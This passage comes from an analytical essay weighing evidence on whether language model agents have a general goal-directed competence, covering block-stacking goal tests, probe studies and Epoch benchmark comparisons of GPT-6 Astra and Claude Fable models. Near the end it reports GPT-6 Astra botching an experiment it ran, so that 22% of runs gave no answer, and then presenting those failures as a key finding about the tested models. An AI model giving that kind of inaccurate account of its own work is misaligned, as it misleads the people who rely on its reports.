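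This is some of the most direct evidence for a general disposition, but it has several weaknesses. Three of the four tasks involve choosing how to divide the blocks, so a model's scores should agree to some extent anyway. All four also use the same simulated blocks. And although the ranking of models was stable, how goal-directed they were varied by task. Several models were fully goal-directed when dividing blocks of known height but not on other tasks.

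A simple habit could also produce a stable ranking. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that strongly favors brevity would take too few measurements, consider too few arrangements and give up on a falling tower. It would look weakly goal-directed on every task, whether it had one planner or many separate routines. A model stuck in a loop, by contrast, can look persistent because it keeps repeating an action.

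The study also measures only how well models pursue goals given in the prompt. In the terms of the earlier table, it can detect a capable planner but not a lasting goal of the model's own. The models date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they often made up the environment's responses. Current agents are far more capable and might give different results.

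*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found both stable and unstable behaviour in a single agent. The agent kept pursuing its goal when its environment changed in ways that left the task equally difficult. It also coped with instrumental goals, which matter only as steps towards something else. But features that resembled goals and were irrelevant to the task influenced its behaviour.

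The agent's robustness is consistent with a general procedure for reaching goals, while its susceptibility to misleading cues is what we would expect if context activates its goals. The same network could have both properties. The study also uses probes, which are small models used to extract information about the goal from the agent's internal activity. A successful probe would show that the information is present, but researchers would have to alter that information and observe the agent's behaviour to learn whether the agent uses it.

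### Similar overall scores, different strengths

Comparisons between the strongest models offer a different kind of evidence about how general their abilities are. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

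If one competence determined performance on everything, the model with the higher overall score should also lead, or at least tie, in every field. The reversal in software engineering suggests that the two models' abilities vary separately across fields, although the differences are small. A newer version of Astra also performs unevenly across fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks from 11 domains, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly in software engineering.

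A high place on the index doesn't guarantee success at realistic work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements on average, so their different strengths did not show in the total. That round used only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), too few for a close comparison of two models.

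Uneven abilities are also compatible with a single competence. Two equally good planners will perform differently if one knows more about chip design and the other more about writing software. The companies trained their models on different data with different methods, and there are no matching specialist models to compare them with, so we can't tell from these differences whether training on some tasks harmed others.

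Failures on realistic tasks may still help distinguish lacking a skill from not using it. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

GPT-6 Astra may have been unable to recognise the mistake, or it may have been able to but never checked. Everitt and colleagues' method could distinguish these explanations by giving the model the same flawed experiment and asking only whether the set-up was sound. If the model found the error then, it had the skill but had failed to apply it to the larger goal.
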